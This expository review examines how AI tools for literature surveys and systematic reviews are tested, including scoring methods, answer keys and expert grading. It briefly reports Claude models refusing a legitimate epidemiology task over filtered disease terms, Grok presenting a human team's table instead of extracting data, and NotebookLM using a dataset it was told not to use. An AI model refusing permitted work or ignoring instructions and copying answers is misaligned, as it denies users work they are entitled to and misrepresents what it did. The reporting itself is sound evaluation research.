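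A judge might mistake fluent academic prose for analysis. To address this concern, Zhang and colleagues manually checked 400 claims from 40 AI surveys that had scored highly for academic value. They found that 94% of the claims were factually correct and that the cited papers directly supported the claim in 91% of cases. This is reassuring about those surveys, but the team reports no such check of low-scoring ones, so we don't know whether higher-scoring surveys have better evidence. In another experiment, they had the programs revise 40 low-scoring surveys using the judges' feedback, without changing the references. Scores rose on all seven criteria for academic value. Because the same judges regraded the surveys, the higher scores could mean either that the analysis improved or that the programs learned what these judges score highly.

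WeaveEval has a more obvious conflict of interest, because GPT-6.1 Sol wrote most of the surveys and also graded them. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and ran several checks. When they regraded six surveys, the overall score moved by 0.8 points on average, far less than SurveyWeave's lead. Longer surveys didn't score higher (the correlation was 0.08), although all the systems they ran had similar target lengths. They also tried DAS-Eval, an older scoring method, with Qwen3.5-397B, a model from a different company, as the judge. SurveyWeave still came first, but it scored 4.58 out of 5 to 4.51 for both Codex and TargetedRAG, and TargetedRAG won 14 of the 36 topics outright. DAS-Eval scores also depended on the judge. On 31 surveys, a GPT judge graded 0.54 points lower than the Qwen judge, and the correlation between their scores was 0.66.

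The benchmarks often disagree about which systems are best. WeaveEval and DAS-Eval rank the six systems that ran on GPT-6.1 Sol with a Kendall correlation of 0.47, so they order roughly three in four pairs of systems the same way. DeepSurvey-Bench has correlations of 0.36 to 0.45 with three earlier benchmarks. Systems also tend to come first in their own developers' tests. SurveyAgent-HKA beat AutoSurvey and SurveyForge on most measures in the evaluation by Bao and colleagues, but finished behind both on WeaveEval, where SurveyWeave came first. *SurveyLens* is an exception, because it placed InteractiveSurvey, an earlier system by the same researchers, slightly below average.

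## Tests that rerun published systematic reviews

Systematic reviews are easier to use as a test than broad surveys because they usually report their eligibility criteria and included studies, and often the data taken from each study. Researchers can give an AI system a published review's question, have it redo the review, and compare its choices, data and conclusion with those in the original.

Testers can have the AI system do the whole review, so that a study missed in the search is also missing from the conclusion, or they can test each stage separately. The first design is closer to real use, but the second makes it easier to see where errors arise. Either way, the score measures agreement with human reviewers, who also make mistakes.

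### Screening and extraction in epidemiology

*Evaluating AI-based Scientific Knowledge Synthesis with Epidemiological Systematic Reviews* (2026) is one of the largest tests of separate stages of the review process. A team from the University of Oxford, Imperial College London and other institutions built AgentSLR, a program that repeats reviews of epidemic diseases by the Pathogen Epidemiology Review Group (PERG) at Imperial College. PERG is reviewing nine pathogens that the World Health Organization considers likely to cause epidemics. The team matched 16,248 open-access articles to PERG's records, which cover screening for seven pathogens and data extraction for four (Ebola, Lassa, SARS and Zika).

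In AgentSLR, an LLM screens titles and abstracts, then the full text of the remaining articles. Finally, it fills in forms on parameters, such as how many people each patient infects; mathematical models of how the disease spreads; and outbreaks, with their dates, places and case numbers. The team ran AgentSLR with five LLMs available in early 2026.

| Model | Abstract screening (F1) | Full-text screening (F1) | Data extraction (F1) | Estimated cost per pathogen |
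|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.65 | $277 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.64 | $14 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.64 | $811 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.67 | $1,348 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.61 | $74 |

GPT-5.2 had the best extraction score but the second-worst screening scores, so a single overall grade would be a poor guide to choosing a model. It cost 96 times as much as gpt-oss-120b, a model from the same company that anyone can download, and did no better on average. The team also tried Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, but both refused the task, which the team attributes to safety filters that react to epidemiological terms.

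The results depended heavily on how the screening was organised. When gpt-oss-120b screened the abstracts and then the full texts, its recall was 0.81. When it skipped the abstracts and read every full text, recall rose to 0.89, but it also included more irrelevant articles, and the cost of converting the PDFs to text rose from $37 to $303. Recall was highest, at 0.92, when the model read only the articles that PERG's reviewers had kept after reading the abstracts. That figure somewhat overstates the model's performance, because every article the reviewers had already rejected counted as a correct exclusion.

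The share of relevant articles that survived both rounds is probably lower than 81%. The team's F1 gives equal weight to two groups, the articles that belong in the review and those that don't, and the published numbers are consistent only if recall does too. A program that rejected every article would then have a recall of 0.5. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.49 on the full texts about Marburg virus.

Data extraction is harder to score because one article can report several estimates, split by age group or region, and nothing in the data shows which of the model's records corresponds to which of PERG's. The team therefore measured three things separately. Flagging is whether the model detected that an article contains a certain kind of data. Count is whether it produced the right number of records, so if PERG has two and the model has five, the model gets two hits and three false positives. Extraction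 is whether the contents of the records are right, which the team can score only after pairing the model's records with PERG's.

For every possible pair, the program calculates a similarity:

$$s(E, \hat{E}) = \sum_k w_k \, \frac{|E_k \cap \hat{E}_k|}{|E_k \cup \hat{E}_k|}$$

Here $E$ is a PERG record and $\hat{E}$ is one of the model's records. $E_k$ and $\hat{E}_k$ are their sets of entries in field $k$, $w_k$ is that field's weight, and the weights add up to 1. The fraction is the number of entries the two records share divided by the number of distinct entries across both. The program then picks the one-to-one pairing of records with the highest total similarity.

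In the team's example, two fields have equal weight. PERG recorded two transmission models in an article. One is an SIR model, in which people go from susceptible to infected to recovered, with vaccination. The other is an SEIR model, which adds a stage for people who have been exposed but aren't yet infectious, with quarantine and vaccination. The LLM produced three records.

| | LLM: SIR, vaccination | LLM: SIR, treatment | LLM: SEIR, quarantine and vaccination |
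|---|---|---|---|
| PERG: SIR, vaccination | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| PERG: SEIR, quarantine and vaccination | 0.25 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

The pairs that score 0.25 get no points for model type, because their types differ, and half of the remaining 0.5 because they share one of two interventions. The best pairing joins the two perfect matches, for a total of 2.00. This leaves the SIR record with treatment unmatched, which lowers the count score but doesn't affect the extraction score.

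For the same reason, a record that the model missed doesn't lower its extraction score. This matters a lot for parameters, where gpt-oss-120b had a count recall of only 0.47. GPT-5.2 produced far too many parameter records, so its recall was 0.83 but its precision was 0.36. Its average extraction F1 of 0.67, the highest of the five, therefore doesn't mean that it extracted two thirds of PERG's data correctly. The models were better at flagging relevant data, with average scores of 0.72 to 0.80.

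gpt-oss-120b often did worst at extracting the parameter values themselves. Its values matched PERG's with an F1 of only 0.14 to 0.23, depending on the pathogen, compared with 0.59 to 0.94 for the method behind the estimate. But six epidemiologists who checked its output against the articles rated it much more favorably, judging 77% of the fields in its parameter records correct. Part of the gap may come from how the program paired estimates, since a correct number counts as wrong if it is compared with a different estimate from the same article.

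The epidemiologists also found serious faults in gpt-oss-120b's work. They judged most of the transmission models it flagged to be irrelevant, and said it confused new findings with results cited from earlier work. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 means usable with moderate supervision, they gave it 4.2 for parameters, 3.9 for outbreaks and 2.8 for transmission models.

Even supervised use could save a lot of time. The program needed about 20 hours per pathogen, and the team estimates that people would need 385. The human estimate may well be low, because it assumes 30 minutes to extract data from one article, whereas *Error rates of human reviewers during abstract screening in systematic reviews* cites an estimate of 53 minutes per reviewer.

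### From search to conclusion

*MetaSyn* (Xie, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested AI systems on whole reviews. About 50 annotators went through more than 34,000 candidates to collect 422 meta-analyses from the Nature Portfolio journals. The team also assembled 140,585 articles from PubMed, a large database of biomedical research, including studies that the reviews included and many that look similar but don't qualify. The results below are for 86 meta-analyses that the team set aside for testing.

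The near misses make the test difficult. One review covers trials that combine exercise with time-restricted eating, which limits meals to certain hours of the day. It requires a control group that does the same exercise. A trial with suitable participants, the right diet and the right outcomes would fit the topic, and a search engine would rank it near the top. But if only the dieting group exercised, the reviewers would have to exclude the trial, because any difference between the groups could come from the exercise. The top 20 search results for this review included trials with different feeding or exercise conditions, as well as trial protocols and earlier reviews. Another review covers diagnosing severe short-sightedness from colour photographs of the retina, and several of its near misses used a different kind of scan.

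For the search, Xie and colleagues trained a retrieval model on the other meta-analyses in their collection. Its top 200 results contained 91.7% of the studies the systems were supposed to find, but on average only about 17 of the 200 (8.4%) belonged in the review.

In the simplest design, an LLM reads the titles and abstracts of all 200 articles and writes a report that lists the ones it included. ProtoMA, the team's own program, explicitly screens each candidate before writing. GPT-Researcher is a deep-research agent. In the results below, all three used the trained retrieval model.

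| System | Correct studies found by the search | Correct studies in the final list (recall) | Precision of the final list | Correct direction of conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One call, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 91.7% | 51.2% | 71.1% | 51.2% |
| One call, GLM-5.1 | 91.7% | 51.0% | 73.5% | 51.2% |
| One call, GPT-5.4 | 91.7% | 48.4% | 76.5% | 55.8% |
| ProtoMA, GPT-5.4 | 79.3% | 39.3% | 62.9% | 59.3% |
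| GPT-Researcher, GPT-5.4 | 72.3% | 30.3% | 76.7% | 52.3% |

Every system lost a large share of the correct studies after finding them. The one-call systems screened candidates with about 95% accuracy, but rejecting all 200 candidates would have been nearly 92% accurate.

To check whether better search results would help, Xie and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 only the correct studies. It still listed just 48% of them, and eight of the 86 reports listed none. GPT-Researcher's recall rose from 30.3% to 48.8% when the correct studies came first in its search results. In the one-call design, recall fell by only one point when GPT-5.4 had to write its own criteria instead of using the original reviewers' criteria.

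Xie and colleagues conclude that the models have trouble applying criteria consistently to each candidate. Another possible explanation is that the models wrote short lists. The one-call systems named 10 to 13 articles per report, although the average test review had 19.5 correct ones and the prompt set no limit. A model that writes a whole report at once might list only important examples. ProtoMA gives stronger evidence of a screening problem, because it screened every candidate and rejected about half of the correct studies it had found. But at that stage it received only the first 500 characters of each abstract, which is often too little to reach the methods. MetaSyn therefore shows that these programs lose many studies during selection. It is weaker evidence about how well GPT-5.4 could screen complete abstracts one at a time.

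The systems' conclusions also often differed from those of the source reviews. Xie and colleagues labelled each source review's main conclusion positive, negative or mixed, and all the main configurations got the label right in 51% to 62% of cases. Finding more studies didn't seem to help. Open Deep Research, another agent, listed only 27.2% of the correct studies but got the label right as often as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which listed nearly twice as many. Some of the disagreements may be about labelling, because "mixed" covers null results, conflicting results and purely descriptive conclusions.

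### Simple fields and fields that need judgement

AgentSLR's extraction scores average over fields of very different difficulty. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Automated Evidence Synthesis in Neuroimaging AI* (Sulaimanov, Sanlier and colleagues, 2026) separates easier fields from harder ones. The team had already reviewed 91 articles about AI for brain imaging, and in February 2026 they asked four models to extract the same 22 fields from each article. Two reviewers first rechecked every human answer against the articles, and a third settled their disagreements.

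Overall, Gemini 3 Pro Preview matched the human answer in 56.4% of cases, Perplexity's Sonar Pro in 52.1%, Claude Opus 4.5 in 51.3% and GPT-5.2 in 46.5%. Accuracy was 89% to 93% for seven simple fields, such as the year and the study design, 47% to 63% for eight intermediate ones, such as the country of the dataset, and 2.7% to 15.5% for the seven that required judgement or information from several parts of the paper.

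Much of this drop is real, but the scoring exaggerates it. An answer counted only if it matched the human entry exactly, after the program had standardised known abbreviations and number formats. All four models scored 0% on the field for a paper's main performance result, which Sulaimanov and colleagues attribute to differences in how the models and the reviewers wrote it. Leaving that field out would raise the best score for difficult fields only from 15.5% to about 18%, but the same problem probably affected other fields. The models named the journal correctly in only 29% to 34% of cases, and they are unlikely to have misread its name in most of the papers.

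For one of the difficult fields, reviewers recorded whether a paper clearly described how it split its data for training and testing. Guessing on a yes-or-no question like this should get about half of the answers right, yet the models agreed with the reviewers in only 3% to 32% of cases. Unless the format was at fault again, the models must have applied a different standard of clarity. A better definition in the prompt might fix that more easily than a better model would. The team turned off the models' extended reasoning and gave them plain text without figures or table layouts, so these are not the best results the models could have achieved.

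Other extraction tests have had much better results. *ChatGPT-4o can serve as the second rater for data extraction*, published in January 2025, reports 92.4% agreement between the model and human reviewers, and errors in 5.2% of the extracted data. GPT-4o is older than any of the models Sulaimanov and colleagues used.

### otto-SR and the case for better-than-human reviewing

The most favourable results come from a program called otto-SR. Christian Cao, then a medical student at the University of Toronto, and his colleagues presented it in June 2025. According to UBC Wiki's *Otto-SR*, a page for health librarians, the program used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to screen studies and o3-mini to extract data.

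The current abstract of the preprint, *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, describes four tests. In the first, otto-SR screened 32,357 search results from five reviews. It kept 96.7% of the studies that the original reviewers included, while graduate-level researchers who repeated the task kept 81.7%. Both rejected about 98% of the irrelevant results. In the second test, otto-SR extracted 4,495 pieces of data from 495 studies with 93.1% accuracy, compared with 79.7% for the human researchers.

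The third test covered risk-of-bias assessment, part of critical appraisal. Agreement with the reference judgements was almost perfect for randomised trials (0.98 on Gwet's AC2, where 1 is perfect) and lower for studies of diagnostic tests (0.74).

In the fourth test, the team used otto-SR to repeat and update the main analyses of 12 Cochrane reviews. It wrongly excluded a median of zero studies per review and found 114 eligible studies, compared with 64 in the originals. Some of the extra studies may be newer than the original reviews. After people had checked the output, the new data made the result statistically significant in two reviews and removed significance in one. In a May 2026 conference abstract with the same title, Cao says the work took two days, compared with about 12 work-years by traditional methods, and calls the performance "superhuman".

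Whether otto-SR was better than people depends on which people it is compared with. In the randomised trial reported in *Single-reviewer abstract screening missed 13 percent of relevant studies* (Gartlehner, Affengruber and colleagues, 2020), pairs of screeners missed only 3%. Otto-SR's recall of 96.7% is about as good, and more impressive because it also covers full-text screening. But the 81.7% that Cao gives for "traditional dual human workflows" looks low next to the result for Gartlehner's pairs. Cao's comparison therefore shows that otto-SR outperformed the researchers in that study, but not that it would outperform an experienced review team.

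Another criticism concerns how much of a review otto-SR automates. The first version of the abstract, reproduced on the library news site infoDOCKET (Price, 2025), called it an "end-to-end agentic workflow" that supports a review "from initial search to analysis". In a *Nature* news story, also excerpted by Price (2025), Justin Clark of Bond University objected that "it only does two of the big tasks of a review". He pointed out that otto-SR didn't design the review, search for studies, judge the risk of bias, analyse the data or write up the results. The current abstract partly addresses this by adding the test on risk of bias and describing the program as automating three laborious tasks. It also no longer claims superhuman performance, although Cao's conference abstract still does.

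*Evaluating AI-based Scientific Knowledge Synthesis with Epidemiological Systematic Reviews*, by the AgentSLR team, raises a further objection. Its table of review programs lists otto-SR as relying on an LLM judge for its evaluation and on people to correct its extractions afterwards. It also lists otto-SR as not tested stage by stage, which is hard to reconcile with otto-SR's abstract. Outsiders can't easily check this because the program had still not been released to the public in 2026, according to UBC Wiki.

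Like Cao and colleagues, Elicit, a company that sells a tool for systematic reviews, reports high recall. It says that its tool has a recall of 97% in abstract screening and correctly rejects 93% of irrelevant articles. For full texts, the figures are 99.5% and 70%. Under the thresholds for evaluating AI review tools in slides from the National Academies, a test would end if recall fell below 80% in screening or 90% in data extraction. The reported recall of both Otto-SR and Elicit is well above the screening threshold.

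### Reaching the same conclusion from the same studies

A system can find every study and copy every number correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion. Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, gave models the right studies to test only how well they draw conclusions. Their test, MedEvidence, has 284 questions from 100 Cochrane reviews. One question is whether stroke prevention is higher, lower or the same when doctors close a hole in the heart with a device instead of prescribing medication. The model reads the three studies the reviewers used and picks one of five answers: higher, lower, no difference, uncertain effect or insufficient data. The review found no difference.

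Polzak and colleagues tested 24 models, the newest from spring 2025. DeepSeek V3 did best, answering 62.4% of the questions correctly, followed by GPT-4.1 with 60.4%. Models designed to reason at length weren't consistently better, and models with extra medical training were usually worse than the general models they came from. Accuracy dropped as the studies got longer.

The models did worst when the correct answer was "uncertain effect". Suppose two small trials find that text-message reminders reduce missed appointments, but each lost track of a third of its patients. Cochrane reviewers might well call the effect uncertain. A model that accepts the trials' results without question would say that reminders work. Polzak and colleagues found that models often gave a definite answer in such cases, which they describe as a lack of scientific scepticism. Asking the models to grade the evidence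 first didn't fix the problem.

Their main support for this is that models did much better when the individual studies agreed with the review's conclusion. DeepSeek V3 was right 92% of the time when every study pointed to the correct answer and 41% of the time when none did. But this comparison is partly circular, because the team classified each study by having DeepSeek V3 read it alone and checking whether the model's answer matched the review's. If the model misunderstood the question or the studies, it would tend to fail both times. Combining studies can also legitimately change the answer, for example when several small trials are each inconclusive but together show a clear effect.

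The 41% is in some ways encouraging, because in those cases DeepSeek V3 reached the reviewers' conclusion from the whole set of studies after failing to reach it from any one of them. Some of these answers may be lucky guesses, but the result suggests that even a model of that generation could do some synthesis. Polzak and colleagues didn't measure how often a second team of experts would choose the same one of the five answers, so it isn't clear how 62% compares with what people would achieve.

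### Why the results diverge

Most of the gap between these tests' results must come from what the testers asked for and how they scored it, because the older model scored higher. Otto-SR extracted data with 93% accuracy using a small model from early 2025, while GPT-5.2, released at the end of that year, matched fewer than half of the entries in the neuroimaging test.

Results vary partly because of the inclusion criteria. In *Validation of automated paper screening for esophagectomy systematic review*, GPT-4 screened 1,967 articles about complications after surgery to remove the oesophagus. It agreed with human reviewers on 86% of the articles when the criteria covered any risk factor around the time of surgery, but on only 79% when they covered only risk factors from before the operation. Narrow criteria often depend on details that abstracts omit or mention only briefly. One of the two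 hardest questions in MetaSyn was about women's participation in delivering water and sanitation projects, a detail that article titles seldom mention.

The wording of screening criteria matters as well as their breadth. *Transforming literature screening*, a test on three published reviews, found that LLMs could reduce one reviewer's workload by 33% to 93%, depending on how the criteria and the model worked together. It suggests involving the model early, while reviewers can still refine the criteria. This could also help human screeners, since a criterion that a model misapplies may be ambiguous to people too. But reviewers who adjust their criteria after seeing the model's choices risk introducing the bias that protocols are supposed to prevent.

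Access to the full text can both improve and worsen results. For Nipah virus, AgentSLR with gpt-oss-120b had an F1 of 0.70 on abstracts and 0.85 on full texts, probably because the full articles resolved questions that the abstracts left open. MedEvidence had full texts for only 114 of its 329 studies, and MetaSyn's one-call systems used only titles and abstracts. However, a longer text gives a model more opportunities to pick the wrong number. Many of AgentSLR's extraction errors involved estimates that appeared in the article but came from earlier research.

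The human reviews used as answer keys also contain mistakes. Before scoring, the AgentSLR team removed records in which PERG's reviewers had entered values that their own form didn't allow. These made up 23% of the Zika records on transmission models and 16% of the Ebola ones, compared with 4% for Lassa. A program can catch this kind of error, but a wrong number in the right format would have stayed in the answer key. Reviewers also make mistakes in screening. *Text mining to support abstract screening for knowledge syntheses* cites research in which individual reviewers found only 47% to 90% of the eligible studies, although pairs missed at most about 1%.

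Suppose that 100 studies meet a review's criteria, and the original reviewers found 90 of them. An AI system finds 86 of those 90 and nine of the ten that the reviewers missed, for a total of 95 with no false inclusions. Measured against the published review, though, its recall is 86/90, or 96%, and its precision is 86/95, or 91%. The test counts the nine additional studies as errors, and no system can score higher on it than the original reviewers.

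An old answer key causes the same problem. In MetaSyn, 55% of the highly ranked articles not included in the source reviews were published after the year the reviewers stopped searching. Some of these may be eligible. MetaSyn's answer key also covers only the studies the team could match to PubMed, about two thirds of the titles in the average test review.

The best remedy is to have people recheck the source whenever the system and the original review disagree, without knowing which one gave which answer. Cao and colleagues used blinded checks like this to build their answer key for data extraction, and they had two people review every discrepancy in the Cochrane updates. This probably explains part of otto-SR's advantage over systems that were scored against uncorrected reviews. A model can also serve as an extra reader during the review itself. In *Using a large language model as a third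 reviewer*, Vivekanantha, Son and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5 this role in full-text screening for three orthopaedic topics. But if people check only disagreements, they won't catch mistakes that the model and the human reviewers both made, such as copying the same wrong number from a confusing table.

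## Experts judging AI-written reviews

A specialist reading an AI-written review can notice problems that LLM judges and comparisons with a published review tend to miss. For example, the review may give a minor paper as much space as a major one, or repeat a mistake that is common in the field. But specialists have little time, so these evaluations are small, and many cover a single topic.

### Short answers that experts preferred

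The best-known result in favour of AI is from OpenScholar, the program that retrieves passages, drafts an answer and criticises its own draft. Asai and colleagues had PhD students and postdoctoral researchers answer research questions in their own fields, spending about an hour on each answer. Sixteen scientists then compared 108 of these answers with OpenScholar's. The scientists preferred OpenScholar's answer 51% of the time when it ran on a small model the team had trained, and 70% of the time when it ran on GPT-4o. They preferred answers from GPT-4o alone to the experts' answers only 31% of the time.

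The 51% is effectively a tie, since tossing a coin for each of 108 comparisons would usually give a result between 41% and 59%. The 70% is well outside that range. GPT-4o on its own did much worse, so most of the improvement must have come from the retrieval and revision that OpenScholar adds.

The AI answers were longer than the human ones, which complicates the comparison. *Nature* published the final paper in February 2026, and Times Higher Education's *New chatbot 'outperforms PhDs on literature reviews'* (2026) gives its figures for average length. The two versions of OpenScholar averaged 706 and 1,447 words per answer, compared with 424 for the human writers. Asai and colleagues attribute the experts' preference mainly to the greater breadth and depth of the AI answers. But a longer answer has room for more studies, and the human writers would presumably have covered more if they had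 spent an afternoon on each question. The preference rates are therefore good evidence that OpenScholar gives researchers a useful first overview, but weaker evidence that it judges the literature as well as an expert, who also decides what to leave out.

OpenScholar's citations were also about as accurate as those of the human experts, according to Nature Asia's *Computer science* (2026), a press release about the paper. Even when plain LLMs cited real papers, most of those papers' abstracts didn't support the claims.

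These were all answers to questions someone else had posed, and answering a set question is a much narrower task than writing a full review. Asai and colleagues caution that systems like theirs can't fully automate the synthesis of scientific literature.

In *ChatGPT-4 and Human Researchers Are Equal in Writing Scientific Introduction Sections*, Sikander, Baker and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 the aims of 18 published medical studies and had it write an introduction for each. Eight assessors rated these and the published introductions without knowing which were which, and the researchers concluded that the two sets were equally good. If a 2023 model could do this, writing a short, fluent background section is a poor test of whether a system can review a field.

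### Finding the articles

Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, tested AI tools on most steps of a review. Their topic was the Spanish plume, a weather pattern in which warm, dry air lies above a moist layer and severe storms can develop over western Europe. David Schultz, a meteorologist, had led a human-written review of the term, published in 2025. He and his co-authors searched for the exact phrase and found 102 peer-reviewed articles that use it. Four are specifically about the plume, 14 use it as an integral part of their argument, and 84 mention it only in passing.

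Testers can rarely measure recall this precisely, because few topics have a fixed phrase that every relevant article must contain. In July and August 2026, the team asked five AI tools, each on its company's entry-level paid plan, to find as many articles with the phrase as they could. The team later repeated the search with two coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, after logging in to the University of Manchester's library.

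| Tool | Model | Articles found, of 102 | Found with library login |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | GPT-5.6 Sol | 42 | 82 |
| ChatGPT Deep Research | GPT-5.6 Sol | 40 | not tested |
| Gemini Deep Research | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16 | not tested |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 5 | 15 | 79 |
| Claude web interface | Claude Opus 5 | 7 | not tested |

The five tools together found 57 articles in the first search. Gemini reported finding 35 but named only 16, so its true total may be higher. Most of the listed articles mention the plume only in passing, and a reviewer could do without many of them. But each tool also missed important articles, finding between 4 and 12 of the 18 that discuss the plume substantially.

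Library access accounts for most of the difference between the two searches. With the library login, Codex found nearly twice as many articles and Claude Code found more than five times as many. Most of the additional articles were in Wiley journals, and both agents reached 53 of the 62 Wiley articles.

Logging in got the agents past paywalls and also past some websites that block automated visitors. Articles in the American Meteorological Society's journals are free to read after a year, but the society's site blocked Claude Code, which found none of the 11 on the list before login. Codex could access the site and found eight. Al Kalbani and colleagues therefore can't say how much of the improvement came from the subscriptions alone.

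Even a subscriber would have trouble finding some of the articles. Web of Science, a subscription database, searches only titles, abstracts and keywords, and returned 11 results for the phrase. Google Scholar, which searches full texts, returned 183. The journal *Weather* published 35 of the 102 articles, and its website has those from before about 2005 only as scanned images, so a search for the phrase can't match their text. Of the articles from that period, the five tools found two of the 11 in *Weather* and seven of the 11 in other journals.

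These obstacles make the ranking of tools hard to interpret. Claude Code and the Claude web interface used the same model, but one found twice as many articles as the other. The team also didn't control logins and browser settings uniformly in the first search. A researcher could reasonably conclude that giving an agent library access is worthwhile, but not that GPT-5.6 Sol is better than Claude Opus 5 at searching. Even with access, Codex missed 20 of the articles and Claude Code missed 23.

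#### The missing middle

The same search is relevant to a complaint that Poe and Dryer made in *The Chronicle of Higher Education* in 2026. According to Al Kalbani and colleagues, Poe and Dryer observed that AI-written reviews cite a few foundational works from the 1980s and early 1990s and a cluster published since 2023, with little in between. They called this gap the "missing middle" and blamed publishers' paywalls.

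The results partly support them. The five tools found 78% of the Spanish plume articles published since 2020, but only 48% of those from 1995 to 2019. With library access, Codex found about the same share of articles from before 2000 (72%) as from 2020 onward (74%), as expected if access were the cause. Claude Code still found a much larger share of recent articles (93%) than of older ones (39%). The list has only four articles from before 1995, too few to show whether AI tools favour old classics.

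Paywalls may not be the whole explanation. Later in the study, the team gave three tools the full text of all 102 articles and asked for a synthesis. One of them, Google's NotebookLM, still cited the oldest and newest articles more often than those in between. The evidence is weak because the team ran NotebookLM only once and the other two tools showed different patterns. But it suggests that a reviewer who gives an AI tool every paper should still check which years it cites.

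#### Other searches

Experts have found similar gaps in medicine. *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools* compared PubMed with ChatGPT-5 and three specialised AI search tools on four topics in cardiology. Human reviewers had included 59 primary references in systematic reviews of those topics, and 26 of these did not appear in any of the five tools' results. However, the tools returned roughly ten articles per query, so they could not be expected to find every reference. The articles from ChatGPT-5 had a median of 130 citations, compared with 31 for those from PubMed. Models writing from memory also tend to cite famous papers, and it seems that giving them a search tool doesn't necessarily correct this.

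AI search improved quickly in 2025. In *Human researchers are superior to large language models*, Sollini, Pini and colleagues asked chatbots to repeat the team's own systematic review of 18 studies on a radioactive treatment for prostate cancer. In February, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash found none of the 18 and invented 30 papers. Two months later, Gemini 2.5 Pro with Deep Research found 13, and all the chatbots had almost stopped inventing papers. Finding studies took the human team about 50 hours and Gemini about five minutes.

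Some of the tools also found the human work they were being compared with, as deep-research agents did in *SurveyLens*. Grok, xAI's chatbot, found Sollini's review online when it was supposed to be extracting data, and presented the human team's table. Al Kalbani and colleagues had to discard a sixth search because NotebookLM, which ran it, used the public dataset behind the Spanish plume review after they had told it not to.

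### Telling a mention from a discussion

Al Kalbani and colleagues gave Codex, Claude Code and NotebookLM the PDFs of 102 articles and asked each tool to fill in a table with 17 columns, including one for the role of the term in the article. They then compared the answers with the human reviewers' division of the articles into substantial discussions and passing mentions.

All three tools recognised the 18 substantial articles, so their recall was 100%. But they also labelled many passing mentions as substantial. Codex did this for 66 of the 84, which gives a precision of

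$$\text{precision} = \frac{18}{18 + 66} = \frac{18}{84} \approx 0.21$$

In other words, if Codex called an article substantial, there was about a one in five chance that the human reviewers agreed.

| Tool | Substantial articles recognised | Passing mentions labelled substantial | Precision | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 18 of 18 | 66 of 84 | 21% | 0.09 |
| NotebookLM | 18 of 18 | 65 of 84 | 22% | 0.09 |
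| Claude Code | 18 of 18 | 34 of 84 | 35% | 0.34 |

Labelling every article substantial would have given a precision of 18/102, or 18%, and Codex and NotebookLM did barely better. Claude Code's labels would be of some use as a first filter, because someone who read only the 52 articles it marked would see all 18 substantial ones and skip the other 50. With Codex, the same person would still have to read 84.

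The tools were much better at copying quotations. Codex supplied quotations for 100 articles, and every one appeared word for word on the page Codex cited. Claude Code's 101 quotations were also exact, but three had the wrong page number. NotebookLM altered seven of its 101 quotations and gave the wrong page for more than half of the others.

The tools may have overrated so many articles because a tool can copy a sentence about a topic without judging whether the article is about that topic. For example, an article about a hailstorm might mention in one sentence that the storm formed during a Spanish plume. A tool can quote that sentence perfectly and fill in a column about hazards, producing a row much like one for an article about the plume itself. To recognize that the sentence is incidental, the tool has to consider the purpose of the rest of the article.

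Sollini and colleagues found a similar difference in medicine. They gave the chatbots the 18 studies and asked them to fill in a table with 198 entries. The best chatbot, DeepSeek R1, got 93% of the entries right. They also built a custom version of ChatGPT to assess each study's risk of bias, which requires judgement. It agreed with the human reviewers only slightly more often than chance, with a kappa of 0.29.

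Some factual columns in the Spanish plume table also required judgement. The human reviewers recorded that seven articles describe a prefrontal trough, an area of low pressure ahead of a cold front. NotebookLM identified six of the seven but also reported a trough in 33 other articles. Codex identified only one of the seven and made no false reports. A reviewer who combined the two tools' tables would have no good way to tell which tool was right about a particular article.

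### Accurate syntheses with little insight

Next, the same three tools each wrote a critical synthesis of the 102 articles, organised around ten themes such as where the air comes from and what researchers disagree about. Two experts, Schultz and Alexandra Anderson-Frey, graded the texts without knowing which tool had written each one. Anderson-Frey, a specialist in severe storms, had not worked on the earlier review. The experts scored every theme from 1 to 5 on five criteria, including veracity (whether the text was accurate) and insight.

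| Tool | Words | Articles cited | Schultz: veracity / insight / overall | Anderson-Frey: veracity / insight / overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 7,480 | 79 | 4.3 / 4.2 / 4.32 | 3.6 / 2.5 / 2.82 |
| NotebookLM | 3,624 | 41 | 4.2 / 3.4 / 3.68 | 3.7 / 2.3 / 2.78 |
| Codex | 3,919 | 27 | 3.7 / 3.2 / 3.34 | 3.8 / 2.4 / 2.92 |

Both experts gave every tool a higher score for veracity than for insight, and Al Kalbani and colleagues conclude that the tools reported the literature without synthesising it. Anderson-Frey's scores clearly support this conclusion, and she called the texts "just a summary without any insights". Schultz's scores support it less well, because he gave Claude Code 4.2 for insight, almost as much as for veracity. His written comments were harsher, and he compared the tools to undergraduates who don't answer the question.

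#### Errors that only an expert would catch

The experts' comments are more informative than their scores. Both objected to how the tools handled the theme on areas of agreement. The prompt allowed the tools to describe something as consensus only if the sources demonstrated it, but all three gave answers that were more confident than the articles justify, and one claimed "absolute consensus". Overstating agreement could do more damage than a wrong page number, because clinicians and policymakers usually read a review to learn how settled a question is.

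A subtler error came from the source articles. One synthesis described the plume as a warm, moist layer. The 1968 paper that first described the mechanism says the plume is warm, dry air above a moist layer, but several later articles make the same mistake as the AI tool. A program that checked the sentence against those articles would have approved it, and a reader would need to know the original definition to notice the error. If the synthesis were published, another article would repeat the mistake.

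However, Claude Code also identified this conflict in its section on research gaps, where it wrote that some articles call the dry air the plume while others use the name for the moist air underneath. This is the kind of pattern across articles that critics say LLMs can't detect, although the prompt had already told the tools to examine how the term's meaning varies.

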